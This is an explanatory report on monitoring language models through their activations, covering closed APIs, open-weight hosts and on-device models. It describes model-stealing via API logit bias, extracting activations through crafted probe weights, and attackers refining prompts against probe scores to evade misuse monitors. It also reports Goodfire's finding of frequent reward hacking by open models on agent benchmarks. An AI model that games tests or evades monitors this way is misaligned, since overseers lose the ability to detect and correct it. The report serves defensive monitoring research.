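Customers can't see the model's full written reasoning either. OpenAI and Anthropic offer summaries, and Anthropic uses a classifier to refuse prompts that ask Claude to reproduce its reasoning word for word. OpenAI and Google also sell embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. Embeddings come from separate models built for search and similar tasks, so a classifier trained on them is a text monitor, even though they look like activations.

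### Can outputs give away the model?

None of this documentation explains why activations are withheld. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) say companies are reluctant to open their models to auditors because of trade secrets and privacy. They also point out that ordinary API access already allows outsiders to reverse-engineer model characteristics, extract training data and train imitations. It is therefore useful to ask how much activations would add to these risks.

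The best-known case of reverse engineering dates from 2024, when Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of commercial models through their APIs. To score every possible next token, a model multiplies its final activation h, a list of d numbers, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = W·h

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the result is a list of 100,000 entries, all determined by only d numbers. If someone collects these lists for many prompts, every list after the first d will be a linear combination of earlier ones. They can find d, the width of the model, by seeing when this starts to happen. The lists also determine W, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

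The APIs returned probabilities only for the top few tokens, but they let customers add a bias to any token. By pushing one token after another into the top few, Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the probabilities for all tokens. For under $20, they recovered the full matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, whose widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. One defence Carlini and colleagues discussed is to reject requests that both add a bias and ask for probabilities.

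This is a limited argument against sharing activations. A customer who received final-layer activations and full token scores could calculate W by ordinary linear regression, but W holds only about 1 billion of the 70 billion parameters in Llama-3.3-70B. Activations from a middle layer would not reveal W directly, although their length would reveal the model's width.

Not every later restriction should be attributed to the attack. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes a feature that returned up to 20 alternatives for each token, and J_Kvt found token probabilities working on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model released a year after the attack became public. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, LossFunctionary asked about their absence from a newer Google interface. The reply was that Google had streamlined the interface for simplicity, so that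 it returned one best answer.

### Copying, privacy and evasion

Imitation is a more serious worry. In distillation, a competitor collects a model's answers and trains a student model to reproduce them. Text reveals only the token the model chose at each step, whereas activations also reveal intermediate results. With the activations at layer 40 of an 80-layer model, a competitor could train the first half of the student to produce those activations and the second half to turn them into answers, and each half is easier to learn than the whole. Engineers already train students on the activations of models they control, which is one of the stated purposes of vLLM's capture feature.

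Distillation from text already works, so it is uncertain how much more a competitor would gain from a frontier model's activations. Training a useful student model takes vastly more data than training a linear probe, for which ten thousand labelled prompts are plenty. The risk of copying is therefore a better reason to set a strict quota on activations than to withhold them completely.

The privacy argument for withholding activations is that they can reveal the text that produced them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou et al., 2025) proved that in standard language models two different prompts almost never produce the same activations, and it recovered prompts exactly. Its method works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activation. This requires the model's weights. An attacker without them could instead send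 in many texts, collect the activations and train a second network to recover the text from them, as researchers have done with embeddings.

A deployer who received activations from its own requests would mostly learn nothing private, because it sent the text. Privacy is at risk when activations reach someone who isn't entitled to read the text, or when a company stores them believing they are anonymous.

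The model may also process or produce text that the deployer did not send, such as instructions the provider hides before the prompt and reasoning the provider keeps to itself. Activations from the reasoning tokens would come close to revealing that reasoning, so a provider that hides the reasoning has good grounds for withholding those activations too. Activations from the customer's prompt contain nothing of the reasoning, because the model processes the prompt before it starts to reason, although they might carry traces of hidden instructions. Google's published misuse probes read only the user's input, so the need to hide reasoning would not rule out a monitor of that kind.

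Data volume, which leads Schmitt-Ulms to rule out putting activations into a response, is no obstacle to returning a score or a small sample.

A better reason for secrecy, at least for misuse monitors, is that it makes evasion harder. A refusal shows an attacker only that the attempt failed. A score would also show whether the last change of wording had helped, so the attacker could improve the attempt step by step. Activations would let an attacker build a rough copy of the provider's probe and calculate such a score themselves. The argument is much weaker for a probe that detects whether the model is deceiving the deployer, because the deployer has no motive to evade it.

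### What a deployer can still do

A deployer can run any text monitor. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free Moderation API or the customer's own filter. The deployer has an advantage over the provider because it knows what its product is for. For example, an insurer can flag a claims assistant that starts to discuss a customer's medical history, which a provider serving thousands of businesses has no reason to consider unusual.

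The customer can also ask the model to assess its own conversation. Oldfield and colleagues found that this works only moderately well without special training. OpenAI's interface might help, because it can return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer cannot read but can send back with the next request. If the customer's settings include reasoning from earlier turns, the model may be able to consult it during the assessment. With Claude, it is safer to ask for a verdict and the evidence for it, because a request for the full reasoning could trigger the extraction classifier.

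The remaining option is to let the provider do the monitoring. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that checks whether an agent has understood its instructions when it takes a consequential action, such as sending out sensitive data or deleting files. OpenAI doesn't mention activations, but the monitor reviews the model's raw reasoning as well as its actions, and a customer's own monitor can't read that reasoning.

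A deployer could lose OpenAI's monitor by using a different API to reach the same model. The monitor covers requests made through the newer Responses API but not the older Chat Completions API. Even on the Responses API, OpenAI can stop a conversation automatically only if the request uses one of three mechanisms that let it recognise a continuation.

The alerts contain little information. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists four types: unintended data transfer, unintended data access, destructive activity and "other". An alert may also give a reason, but OpenAI derives it from the type, so it adds no information. The alert has no score and identifies only the request and response, not the action that caused concern, so the deployer has to find the problem in its own logs. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, the agent may already have deleted files by the time the alert arrives.

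Some businesses will not let a provider keep their text for monitoring. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In August, OpenAI announced an alternative, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns of misuse across a customer's conversations, which stay on the customer's infrastructure or are encrypted with keys the customer holds. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.

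Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers will be able to keep the logs in their own storage and choose fully automated review, and that broad availability is planned for autumn 2026.

### Could the provider return only a score?

Private Safety Processing hides the customer's text from the provider but gives the provider a small signal about it. The same idea could work in reverse, with the provider running a customer's or auditor's probe and returning only the score.

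*Goyal and colleagues* offer some evidence that such a narrow service could be useful. They trained lie detectors on four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, giving the detectors access first to the reply, then also to token probabilities, then to hidden layers from the output inwards. Adding the first hidden layer helped most. Adding more layers did not always help with kinds of lies that were absent from the training data. The first layer is next to W, so a provider worried about extraction would be least willing to share its raw activations, and returning a score instead would be an attractive compromise.

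How much a score protects depends on who chooses the probe. Suppose the provider accepts any weights w and returns the exact score

s = w·x

for the activation x of a prompt's last token. A customer who wants x itself can submit w = (1, 0, 0, …), for which the score is the first entry of x, then w = (0, 1, 0, …) for the second entry, and so on. For a model as wide as Llama-3.3-70B, 8,192 such probes reveal the entire activation. If the provider runs a hundred probes with each request, the customer needs to send the same prompt 82 times.

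Averaging over all tokens would not prevent this. Adding a token to the end of a text leaves the activations of the earlier tokens unchanged, so the customer can send the text with and without its last token and compute

xₙ = n·x̄ₙ − (n − 1)·x̄ₙ₋₁

where x̄ₙ is the average activation of the first n tokens.

The provider should therefore limit the number of different probes more tightly than the number of requests. One fixed probe reveals a single number about each text, however many texts the customer sends. Fifty probes reveal at most fifty numbers per text, compared with 8,192 in the full activation. A customer could still train a student model on those numbers, but they would contain far less information than full activations.

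Returning a yes or no instead of a score reduces the leak further, provided the threshold is also fixed. A customer who can move the threshold can halve the range of possible scores with each request, so ten requests narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. If the provider adds random noise, the customer can repeat the request and average the noise away. To prevent this, the provider would have to add the same noise every time it received the same text.

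Having the provider fit the probe would be safer still. The customer would upload labelled examples and never see the weights or the activations. The provider could also refit the probe whenever it updated the model. Claude customers would also need the provider to fit probes for other models, because when a classifier blocks a request, the API can pass the request to a different model, for which the original probe would be useless.

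This arrangement suits a deployer better than an auditor, because an auditor's examples show the provider exactly what the auditor is looking for, and the provider could train the model to pass. Both deployers and auditors also have to trust that the provider ran the right probe on the right model. Test cases with known answers would catch a broken service but might not catch a dishonest provider, who could recognise the tests.

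The three providers' documentation includes no such service, though there is no obvious technical barrier to one. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research project, already runs researchers' code on the internals of open-weight models that it hosts. A similar service for closed models still needs a provider willing to build it, and perhaps customers who ask for it.

### What can the end user find out?

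What users can see depends on whether they deal with the provider directly. When misalignment monitoring stops a user's agent in ChatGPT, the user can often open a page of findings, compare them with the agent's recent actions and allow the agent to continue. But according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the chat may end without a detailed explanation if the user is on a mobile phone or if OpenAI retains no data. Not retaining data protects users' privacy, but it can also leave them with less information about why a monitor intervened.

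A policyholder who uses an insurer's claims assistant sees only what the insurer passes on. The insurer receives the refusal category, the safety alert and the name of the model that answered. If Fable refuses and an older model answers instead, Anthropic marks the change in its response to the insurer, but the policyholder may see only a slightly worse answer.

The policyholder may also have an identifier in the provider's records without knowing it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* encourages deployers to send a stable code for each end user, preferably a scrambled version of an email address or user name. After a serious violation, OpenAI can block that code from its models, and it currently cannot unblock it. If a deployer sends no codes, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation in cybersecurity cases, so one person's behaviour can cut off everyone else.

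OpenAI account holders can appeal a warning through a link in the notification email. OpenAI asks users who report repeated mistaken blocks for the request ID, if they have it. People using another company's product usually don't have the ID, so their complaint has to go through the deployer.

Users cannot tell from a response whether a monitor read the model's activations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, written for a general audience, describes the company's detection systems as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to act as classifiers. To learn about the probes, users would have to read the research papers and system cards, which still would not show whether a probe had flagged a particular conversation.

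## Who can monitor an open-weight model, and who can make them do it?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who can run the model can also read its activations. A hospital, a university and a fraudster who download the same weights all get the access that Anthropic and Google reserve for themselves with their closed models. The developer can't see the requests, because they now go to other people's machines. It also can't stop an answer, close an account or take the model back. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI released. People used it to make sexual images of children, and by then so many copies existed that the company had no practical way to undo the damage.

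Whether anyone monitors an open model therefore depends on who hosts each copy, and on whether that host wants a monitor.

### A deployer with its own servers

A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has much the same access to the model's internal states as Anthropic has to Claude's, but it usually lacks a probe to monitor them.

Meyoyan and Del Corro show that a small team can train an internal-state monitor from public data. They used ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 user prompts to chatbots, labelled for toxicity. They saved the model's activations once and reused them for training, which made it practical to try about 100 settings per dataset. Their attention probe reached an F1 score of 84.5 on Llama-3.2-3B, 86.2 on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and 83.8 on Qwen3-30B, so the choice of model made little difference.

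The choice of training data mattered far more. Training the Llama probe on a different public collection, WildGuardMix, lowered its score on ToxicChat to 72.9, and the simplest probe's score fell from 73.5 to 53.3. Text monitors had similar trouble, and the best guard model in the comparison, with 7 billion parameters, scored 70.8. A deployer that trains only on public data should expect a similar loss on its own customers' messages, and would benefit from labeling some of them.

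### A deployer that rents the model

A company that rents an open model through a hosting company is back in the position of an API customer. Together AI's *Create chat completion*, documentation from May 2026, lets customers request the log-probabilities of up to 20 alternatives for each token and name a moderation model to check the text. It has no option for activations. Fireworks AI's *Create Chat Completion*, from October 2026, has none among its request settings either, although customers who train models can get a record of which "experts" processed each token. (Some large models are divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them at a time.)

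Companies that host open-weight models could read the models' activations. Engineers at Fireworks AI did this with Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-9B, using the J-Lens, a trained probe that Anthropic researchers introduced, to see which words the models were likely to produce before they wrote anything. But this was a demonstration, and the company's chat interface doesn't offer the J-Lens to customers.

Even so, the renter is better off than a Claude customer. Token probabilities are more dependable here than from the closed providers, so a renter can often calculate the gap between the probabilities of two possible answers, as Oldfield and colleagues did. The renter can also download the checkpoint and replay its logs. A replayed chat log might differ from the text the model originally processed, because Fireworks AI's servers, depending on the settings, remove the model's earlier reasoning from a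 conversation before the next turn. On request, however, Fireworks AI returns the numerical codes of the exact tokens the model read and wrote, which the renter can replay instead.

A renter that wants to monitor the model live can rent machines instead of paying for a hosted model's outputs, and install the serving engine itself. It then becomes the host and does all of a host's engineering work.

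### A shared laboratory for model internals

The largest open models are too big for most people who might want to study them. Bau puts the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, keeps large models loaded and runs outsiders' experiments on them. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for education and research users with an American affiliation or collaborator.

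*NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, describes how a researcher can run a probe on a model hosted on NDIF's servers. The researcher writes a short program on their computer using the NNsight library. The program might run a prompt, take the activation at layer 31, multiply it by the probe's weights and save the result. NNsight turns these steps into a graph and sends it to NDIF, whose servers run the steps as part of the model's computation and return only the values the researcher marked for saving, such as the probe's score. Several researchers can share one loaded copy of a model.

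NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B among the hosted models and says researchers can have others deployed on demand, including particular checkpoints. A university could therefore use NDIF to fit a probe, test one that a vendor has published or replay the transcript of an incident. NDIF processes only the prompts that researchers send it, so the university could not use it to monitor a company's customers. A company that wanted help with an incident would have to hand over the transcript, including the personal data in it.

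### Sharing rules instead of probes

Small deployers have more trouble finding good labelled examples than software. Cybersecurity teams have long dealt with a similar shortage by sharing detection rules for tools such as Snort, which inspects network traffic. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the same for activations. Because a probe fits only one checkpoint, the shared material is plain-text rules and example sentences, from which each host trains its own detector.

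The rules combine "cognitive elements", which are narrow descriptions of what the model is doing or dealing with, such as making a threat or discussing tax. Rozenfeld and colleagues defined 23 elements and nine rules, among them

phishing = creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information)  
tax scam = making a threat AND taxation

The host teaches a detector the element "making a threat" by prompting its own model to rewrite 300 threatening sentences while thinking about making threats, and recording the activations as the model writes. A small network learns to recognise all 23 elements token by token. In most of the experiments, a rule fired if the required elements had appeared anywhere in the conversation so far. Because each element has its own detector output, a reviewer can see which words triggered the rule.

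The same text files worked on four models from different developers, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On Mistral-7B, the rules' balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations passed) averaged 96%. The rules raised almost no false alarms, even on harmless conversations about related topics, and added 0.21 ms to the model's 31.8 ms per token.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations. The false positive rate was 0.8% on one existing collection of harmless conversations and 8.8% on another, and no host could block 8.8% of ordinary users. Some of the rules are also very broad. The election propaganda rule, "creating content AND electoral politics", would cover a neutral guide to voter registration. But a host can see that in the rule and narrow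 it, which it can't do with a probe trained on examples labelled "misuse".

Rozenfeld and colleagues also compared their rules with GPT-4, after telling it what to look for. GPT-4 did as well as the rules on plain conversations. When the harmful material was diluted with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught as little as 12% of one category, while the rules still caught more than 85% of every category. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might miss less of the diluted material. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), which covered the method's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, called it "still a research project". The proposal depends on many organisations contributing rules, as they do for Snort.

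### Hiring a company to build the monitor

A deployer can also hire specialists such as Goodfire, which gives away some of its tools. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* provides trained sparse autoencoders, so anyone hosting either model doesn't have to train their own.

In September 2026, Goodfire published monitors for reward hacking, or gaming a task's scoring. Its researchers ran three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. They found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. The count seems broad, because Goodfire's description of the behaviour includes copying a memorised solution, which breaks the instructions, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a model could do without cheating.

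The researchers found the internal signal by subtracting average activations on short pieces of synthetic code, the same simple method that MacDiarmid and colleagues used on their sleeper agent. To check what the resulting direction represented, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One text described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-translation program that hid information it would need later. Neither text is code, so the direction evidently represents something more general than a quirk of the training examples.

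Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning missed, and that the probes worked well beyond their training data. The company has a commercial interest in these results, but the three models are open, so a rival laboratory with enough hardware can train the same probes and check the results.

The best-documented case of a deployer using probes in production is Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which Goodfire and Rakuten wrote together in 2025, describes a filter that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to Rakuten's AI agents and removes them before further processing. The probes run on Llama 3.1 8B, a "sidecar" model that processes the same messages, rather than on the model that answers the user.

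Rakuten could not train on its customers' personal data, so the training examples were synthetic. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features handled the switch to real messages better than probes on raw activations, and reached an F1 score of 96%. Asking the same Llama model to find the personal data scored 51%. Large commercial models that did about as well as the probes cost 10 to 500 times as much. However, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a text classifier much smaller than the sidecar, matched the probes at finding the exact items and beat them on a looser measure. Goodfire concedes that a fine-tuned classifier is sometimes the better choice, and argues for probes mainly because adding another one to a running sidecar takes little data and almost no computation.

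Rakuten's filter is a probe used in production, but it works as a text monitor and could screen text for a closed model just as well.

### Does a probe survive an update?

Hosts keep changing open models after release, compressing them to save memory and fine-tuning them for particular jobs, often without telling whoever built the monitor. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how these changes affect a probe that nobody retrains.

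Duan trained linear probes on the original versions of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal data, and distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan then applied 12 kinds of update to the models. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. The other seven involved fine-tuning with LoRA adapters on general instructions, on safety or on removing personal data. Duan tested some adapters as separate weights and some after merging them into the model. For the QLoRA version, Duan trained the adapter on a model already compressed to 4 bits. With six layers and five training runs per probe, the experiment produced 2,520 comparisons.

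| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantization (bitsandbytes) | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

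Quantization did little harm to the probes, as ProbeX also found for the standard methods. Fine-tuning damaged nearly half of them and made about one in seven unusable. The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the comparisons for personal data showed a large drop, compared with 8% for the probe that distinguished unsafe requests from those that only sounded unsafe. That probe still worked even when the fine-tuning was aimed at safety, so retraining a behaviour does not necessarily damage the probe that detects it.

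The losses are larger at the settings a host would use in practice. The high-stakes probe's AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but at a 1% false positive rate, the share of cases it caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

In most cases the information was still in the activations but had moved to a different direction. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The old probes could also be repaired without new labels. To do this, the host runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix A that turns each new activation x′ into an approximation of the old one, and gives the old probe A·x′. In a further test, 111 of 216 comparisons needed repair, and this method met the success standard in all of them. That standard was lenient, requiring recovery of only half the lost AUROC, but for personal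 data and harmful requests the scores returned almost to their original level. The method needs the old checkpoint, which the host of an open model can keep indefinitely.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail before anyone tested them, using features such as the type of update, the layer and how widely the probe separated the two classes. For a family of updates new to the predictor, its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, against 0.58 for a simple table of past averages. For a new model, it was hardly better than the table (0.67 against 0.64). A host with one probe is better off rerunning its test set than using the predictor. The predictor could help a company that serves hundreds of customers' fine-tuned models decide which monitors to check first.

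A monitor can stop working as intended after an update even if its AUROC is still good, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold the host has fixed. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the host sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so that 1% exceed it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless average, so 15% of harmless prompts exceed it.

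Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, observed a change of just this size. They set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, then replaced the model with a publicly released update. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would add about 141,000 false alarms a day on a million harmless prompts. No AUROC moved by more than 0.006, and Duan's criteria would have classed none of the 18 probes as stale. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reused probes on later models trained from the same base. According to Shire and Kim, it found that on some of those models the probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

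Resetting the threshold fixes this and needs no harmful examples. The host runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. Shire and Kim found that this returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons they report. Duan's matrix repair often left the rate well off target, so a host that uses it should reset the threshold afterwards.

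Some researchers are trying to build probes that don't depend on one model's coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by its relation to a fixed list of reference texts, a₁ to a_k:

R(x) = (angle between g(x) and g(a₁), …, angle between g(x) and g(a_k))

Here g(x) joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long vector. This vector's length can differ between models, but R(x) always has k numbers, so a probe trained on one model can run on another once the host has processed the reference texts. For unsafe answers in the BeaverTails dataset, the probe's AUROC was 0.949 on the model it was trained on and 0.864 on a new one. On the Toxic-chat dataset, the figures were 0.875 and 0.836.

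The method sometimes fails on a model where an ordinary probe would have worked, so a host still needs labelled data to test it. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) finds that retraining on the new model is inexpensive and usually preferable if the host has the original labelled texts. Portable probes are mainly for a host that has lost those texts or never had the right to see them.

### What can a developer do at release?

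These results suggest that a developer should publish a probe and a threshold with its weights, for hosts that run the model unchanged or only compressed. Hosts that fine-tune the model would benefit more from the labelled texts used to train the probe and a set of harmless prompts for resetting the threshold. Including a few test prompts with their expected scores would let hosts detect a serving engine that passes the wrong values to the probe. These files would add very little to the size of the model download.

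Such a package would help a hospital that wants a monitor but has nobody to build one. A host that doesn't want one could leave the file out, because the model gives the same answers without the probe. If the developer wrote the check into the software that runs the model, the host could delete those lines. Publishing a probe also lets attackers rewrite a request on their own machines until the probe no longer flags it, then send it to every host that uses the same probe. This is a reason to publish the texts and let each host fit its own probe, although probes fitted to the same texts and model will resemble one another.

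A developer could require monitoring in the licence but would struggle to find out who complied, because a silent monitor doesn't change the model's answers. An outsider could test for a monitor that blocks requests by sending some it should block, but only if the host offers a public service. Outsiders can't test a model that a private user runs alone, and that user is the only person who could act on an alarm. No internal-state monitor will run if the user doesn't want to be monitored.

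Other parties have more influence over hosting companies than the developer does. A deployer can make monitoring a condition of its hosting contract, much as it might ask for encryption. Few people can run the biggest open models at home, so hosting companies are the most likely place to reach their users. Monitors there would cover many of those users, but would miss groups that can afford to rent bare machines and people who use smaller models.

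Bau proposes that developers, instead of releasing a model's weights, place the model on a shared service like NDIF, where outsiders could read and even change its internals without ever holding the weights. The operator could limit how much data leaves the service, so that copying a very large model would take months or years, and could still update the model when someone discovered a new risk. This would be nearly as good as having the weights for a researcher, but not for a hospital that chose an open model so that patient records would never leave the building.

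## Who can monitor a model that runs on a phone or laptop?

When a model runs on a phone or laptop, its activations stay on the user's machine, but the user can't necessarily read them. A model that comes with the operating system runs in a part of the system that Apple or Google controls, and apps send it requests much as they would to a cloud API. The activations of an open-weight model that an app includes or the user downloads are much easier to read, because whoever installs the model also chooses the software that runs it.

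### Models built into the operating system

Apple includes a language model in iOS, macOS and its other operating systems. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), an Apple talk for app developers, gives its size as about 3 billion parameters. Apple's *Foundation Models*, the current overview of the interface, and its *SystemLanguageModel* do not list activations or safety scores. The first covers prompts, images, tool calls, structured output and session transcripts, and the second adds a token counter and the maximum length of text.

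The system runs checks, which Apple calls guardrails, on everything that enters the model, including the app's own instructions, and everything that comes out. If a check fails, the app receives an error. Apple says it trained the guardrails itself but doesn't say whether they take text or activations as input.

Google's equivalent is Gemini Nano, which runs inside an Android system service called AICore. In *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, Zhang and Couque (2024) say that safety filters check both the prompt and the result before the app receives any output, but they don't explain what the filters read either. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, apps can get text, structured output and embeddings for search, and developers are "solely responsible" for the safety of their own apps.

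An app developer may therefore need a safety signal that the phone has already computed but be unable to get it. *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, a post on Apple's forum, describes an app that discourages social media use. The app asks the model whether a user seems to be in deep distress, so that it can show crisis support, but the guardrails often block the exchange and the app gets no answer. The developer asks Apple for more specific errors. Another post, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, reports that the guardrails blocked a harmless sporting name. Apple lets the app loosen the guardrails for plain text, but they still block structured output.

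An app can't attach its own probe, even with the user's permission. AICore follows the rules of Android's Private Compute Core, an isolated part of the operating system. Only certain system packages may connect to AICore, and Google can change the list of allowed packages only through a full Android update.

Apple and Google could add probes themselves. They control the weights and the software that runs them, and Apple's system model changes only with the operating system, about twice a year, so each update could include a matching probe. Oli Gaymond, one of the speakers in a talk on Android, compared AICore to a managed cloud service, according to the conference's account (AI Engineer, 2026). For monitoring, the main difference is that AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers, so Google would have to train its probes on synthetic or test data and would find it hard to learn how often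 they were wrong in use.

It would also need several probes. Google lists three generations of Gemini Nano on current devices, and Zhang and Couque describe LoRA adapters that fit the model to particular apps. In Duan's tests, such adapters often made probes stale, so a probe for the base model might need refitting for each adapter.

### Models that an app or a user installs

Apple also packages open models such as Qwen and Mistral for apps to run on its chips, according to its *Integrate on-device AI models into your app using Core AI*. Whether an app's developer can read these models' activations depends on the runtime, the program that runs the model.

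| How the model runs | Can the app's developer read activations? |
|---|---|
| Apple's built-in model | No documented way |
| Gemini Nano through AICore | No documented way |
| Core AI, Apple's new runtime | Yes, if the developer makes them an output before conversion |
| MLX, Apple's open-source library | Yes, by changing the model's code |
| Hugging Face Transformers on a laptop | Yes, with an ordinary hook |
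| llama.cpp, an open-source runtime | Possible by changing its code; Undercurrent's adapter is only planned |

The table does not include LiteRT, Google's runtime for developers' own models. The same talk presents LiteRT models as customizable, so developers may also be able to add an output before converting a model, but they would have to test this.

Phone chips are the main obstacle to monitoring because they run a compiled version of the model. Apple's *Dive into Core AI model authoring and optimization* (2026) shows how a developer exports a model from PyTorch, names its inputs and outputs, converts it, and then specialises it for the device's chip. Core AI can combine several operations into one, so the intermediate values may never exist in memory. The finished model returns only the outputs the developer named.

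A developer who wants a monitor should therefore add the probe before conversion. The model would then return two things for each token:

next-token scores, and s = σ(w·h₁₄ + b)

Here h₁₄ is the activation after layer 14, and w and b are the probe's weights and bias. The chip would run the probe as part of the model, and the app would receive one extra number. If w and b were inputs instead of fixed values in the file, the developer could change the probe without converting the model again. This use needs only the named inputs and outputs that every converted model has, though Apple doesn't demonstrate it. The extra output might stop Core AI from combining operations at that point, which would slow the model. The developer would have to measure the slowdown.

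Developers can see much more while they are building an app. Apple's *Core AI Debugger* runs a model on a connected phone or Mac and shows the intermediate values. In Apple's demonstration, engineers compressed an image model with 850 million parameters from over 3 GB to about 430 MB, and the compressed model failed to detect one of the flowers in a photograph. They compared its intermediate values with those of the original model and traced most of the damage to a part that held only 4% of the parameters. When they left that part uncompressed, the model detected the flower again. A developer could use the same comparison to check that compression has preserved the layer that a probe reads. But the debugger is a development tool and can't monitor an app on customers' phones.

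The end user of an app that runs a model on a phone or laptop usually can't read the model's activations, because the developer decides what the app shows. But a user who runs an open-weight model directly on a laptop can attach a probe as a researcher would.

### Memory and battery

In Apple's *Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), a recorded question session, the company's engineers advise developers to keep models on iPhones below about 2 GB, because the camera and other apps need memory too. They estimate that a model with about 6 billion parameters could fit if each weight took up only 2 bits:

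6 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.5 GB

That leaves almost no room for a text monitor that is itself a language model. WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, would need 1.75 GB even at 2 bits per weight. Its F1 score on the WildGuardMix collection was 88.9. The attention probe that Meyoyan and Del Corro attached to Llama-3.2-3B scored 88.6, and its 35 million parameters would take up 70 MB at 16 bits each. Their simplest probe scored 82.8 and would take up about 6 KB. Probes are attractive on a server mainly because they save computation, but on a phone the memory they save may matter more.

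The Llama model in those tests took up 6.5 GB, so a phone would need a heavily compressed version. Standard 8-bit and 4-bit compression seldom harms probes, but 2-bit compression is far more severe, and the scores might not hold.

An app can avoid using its own memory for a model by calling the system's model, which iOS loads once and shares among apps. But the app can't read that model's activations. A developer who needs them has to use a different model, which may take up most of the memory available.

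Limits on requests and battery use also favour probes, because a probe built into the forward pass would add no requests. Google restricts how many requests an app can send to Gemini Nano in a short period and how much battery the app can use over a longer one. If an app asks Gemini Nano to check its own answers, those checks count towards the same limits. The app must also be in the foreground to use the model, so it can't review the day's conversations overnight while the phone charges. Apple allows background requests, but on iPhones the system may reject them when it is busy.

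Long inputs are less of a problem for monitors on small devices. Apple's on-device model accepts about 4,000 tokens, so an attacker can't hide a harmful sentence among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, which was a problem for Google's cloud probes.

### A test on a laptop

Khatri measured how much time probes add on a laptop by running Undercurrent with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The model ran on the laptop's main processor and wrote 64 tokens in response to each of 16 prompts. Khatri attached eight small neural probes to different layers, and each probe read every new token. Together the probes took 1.28 ms per token, or 0.16 ms each. Each token took about 47 ms including the probes, which accounted for about 2.7% of that time.

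Khatri timed the probes directly because overall speed varied too much between runs to show their effect. Several runs with probes were slightly faster than the run without any. The probes had random weights, which is fine for testing speed but meant they couldn't detect anything.

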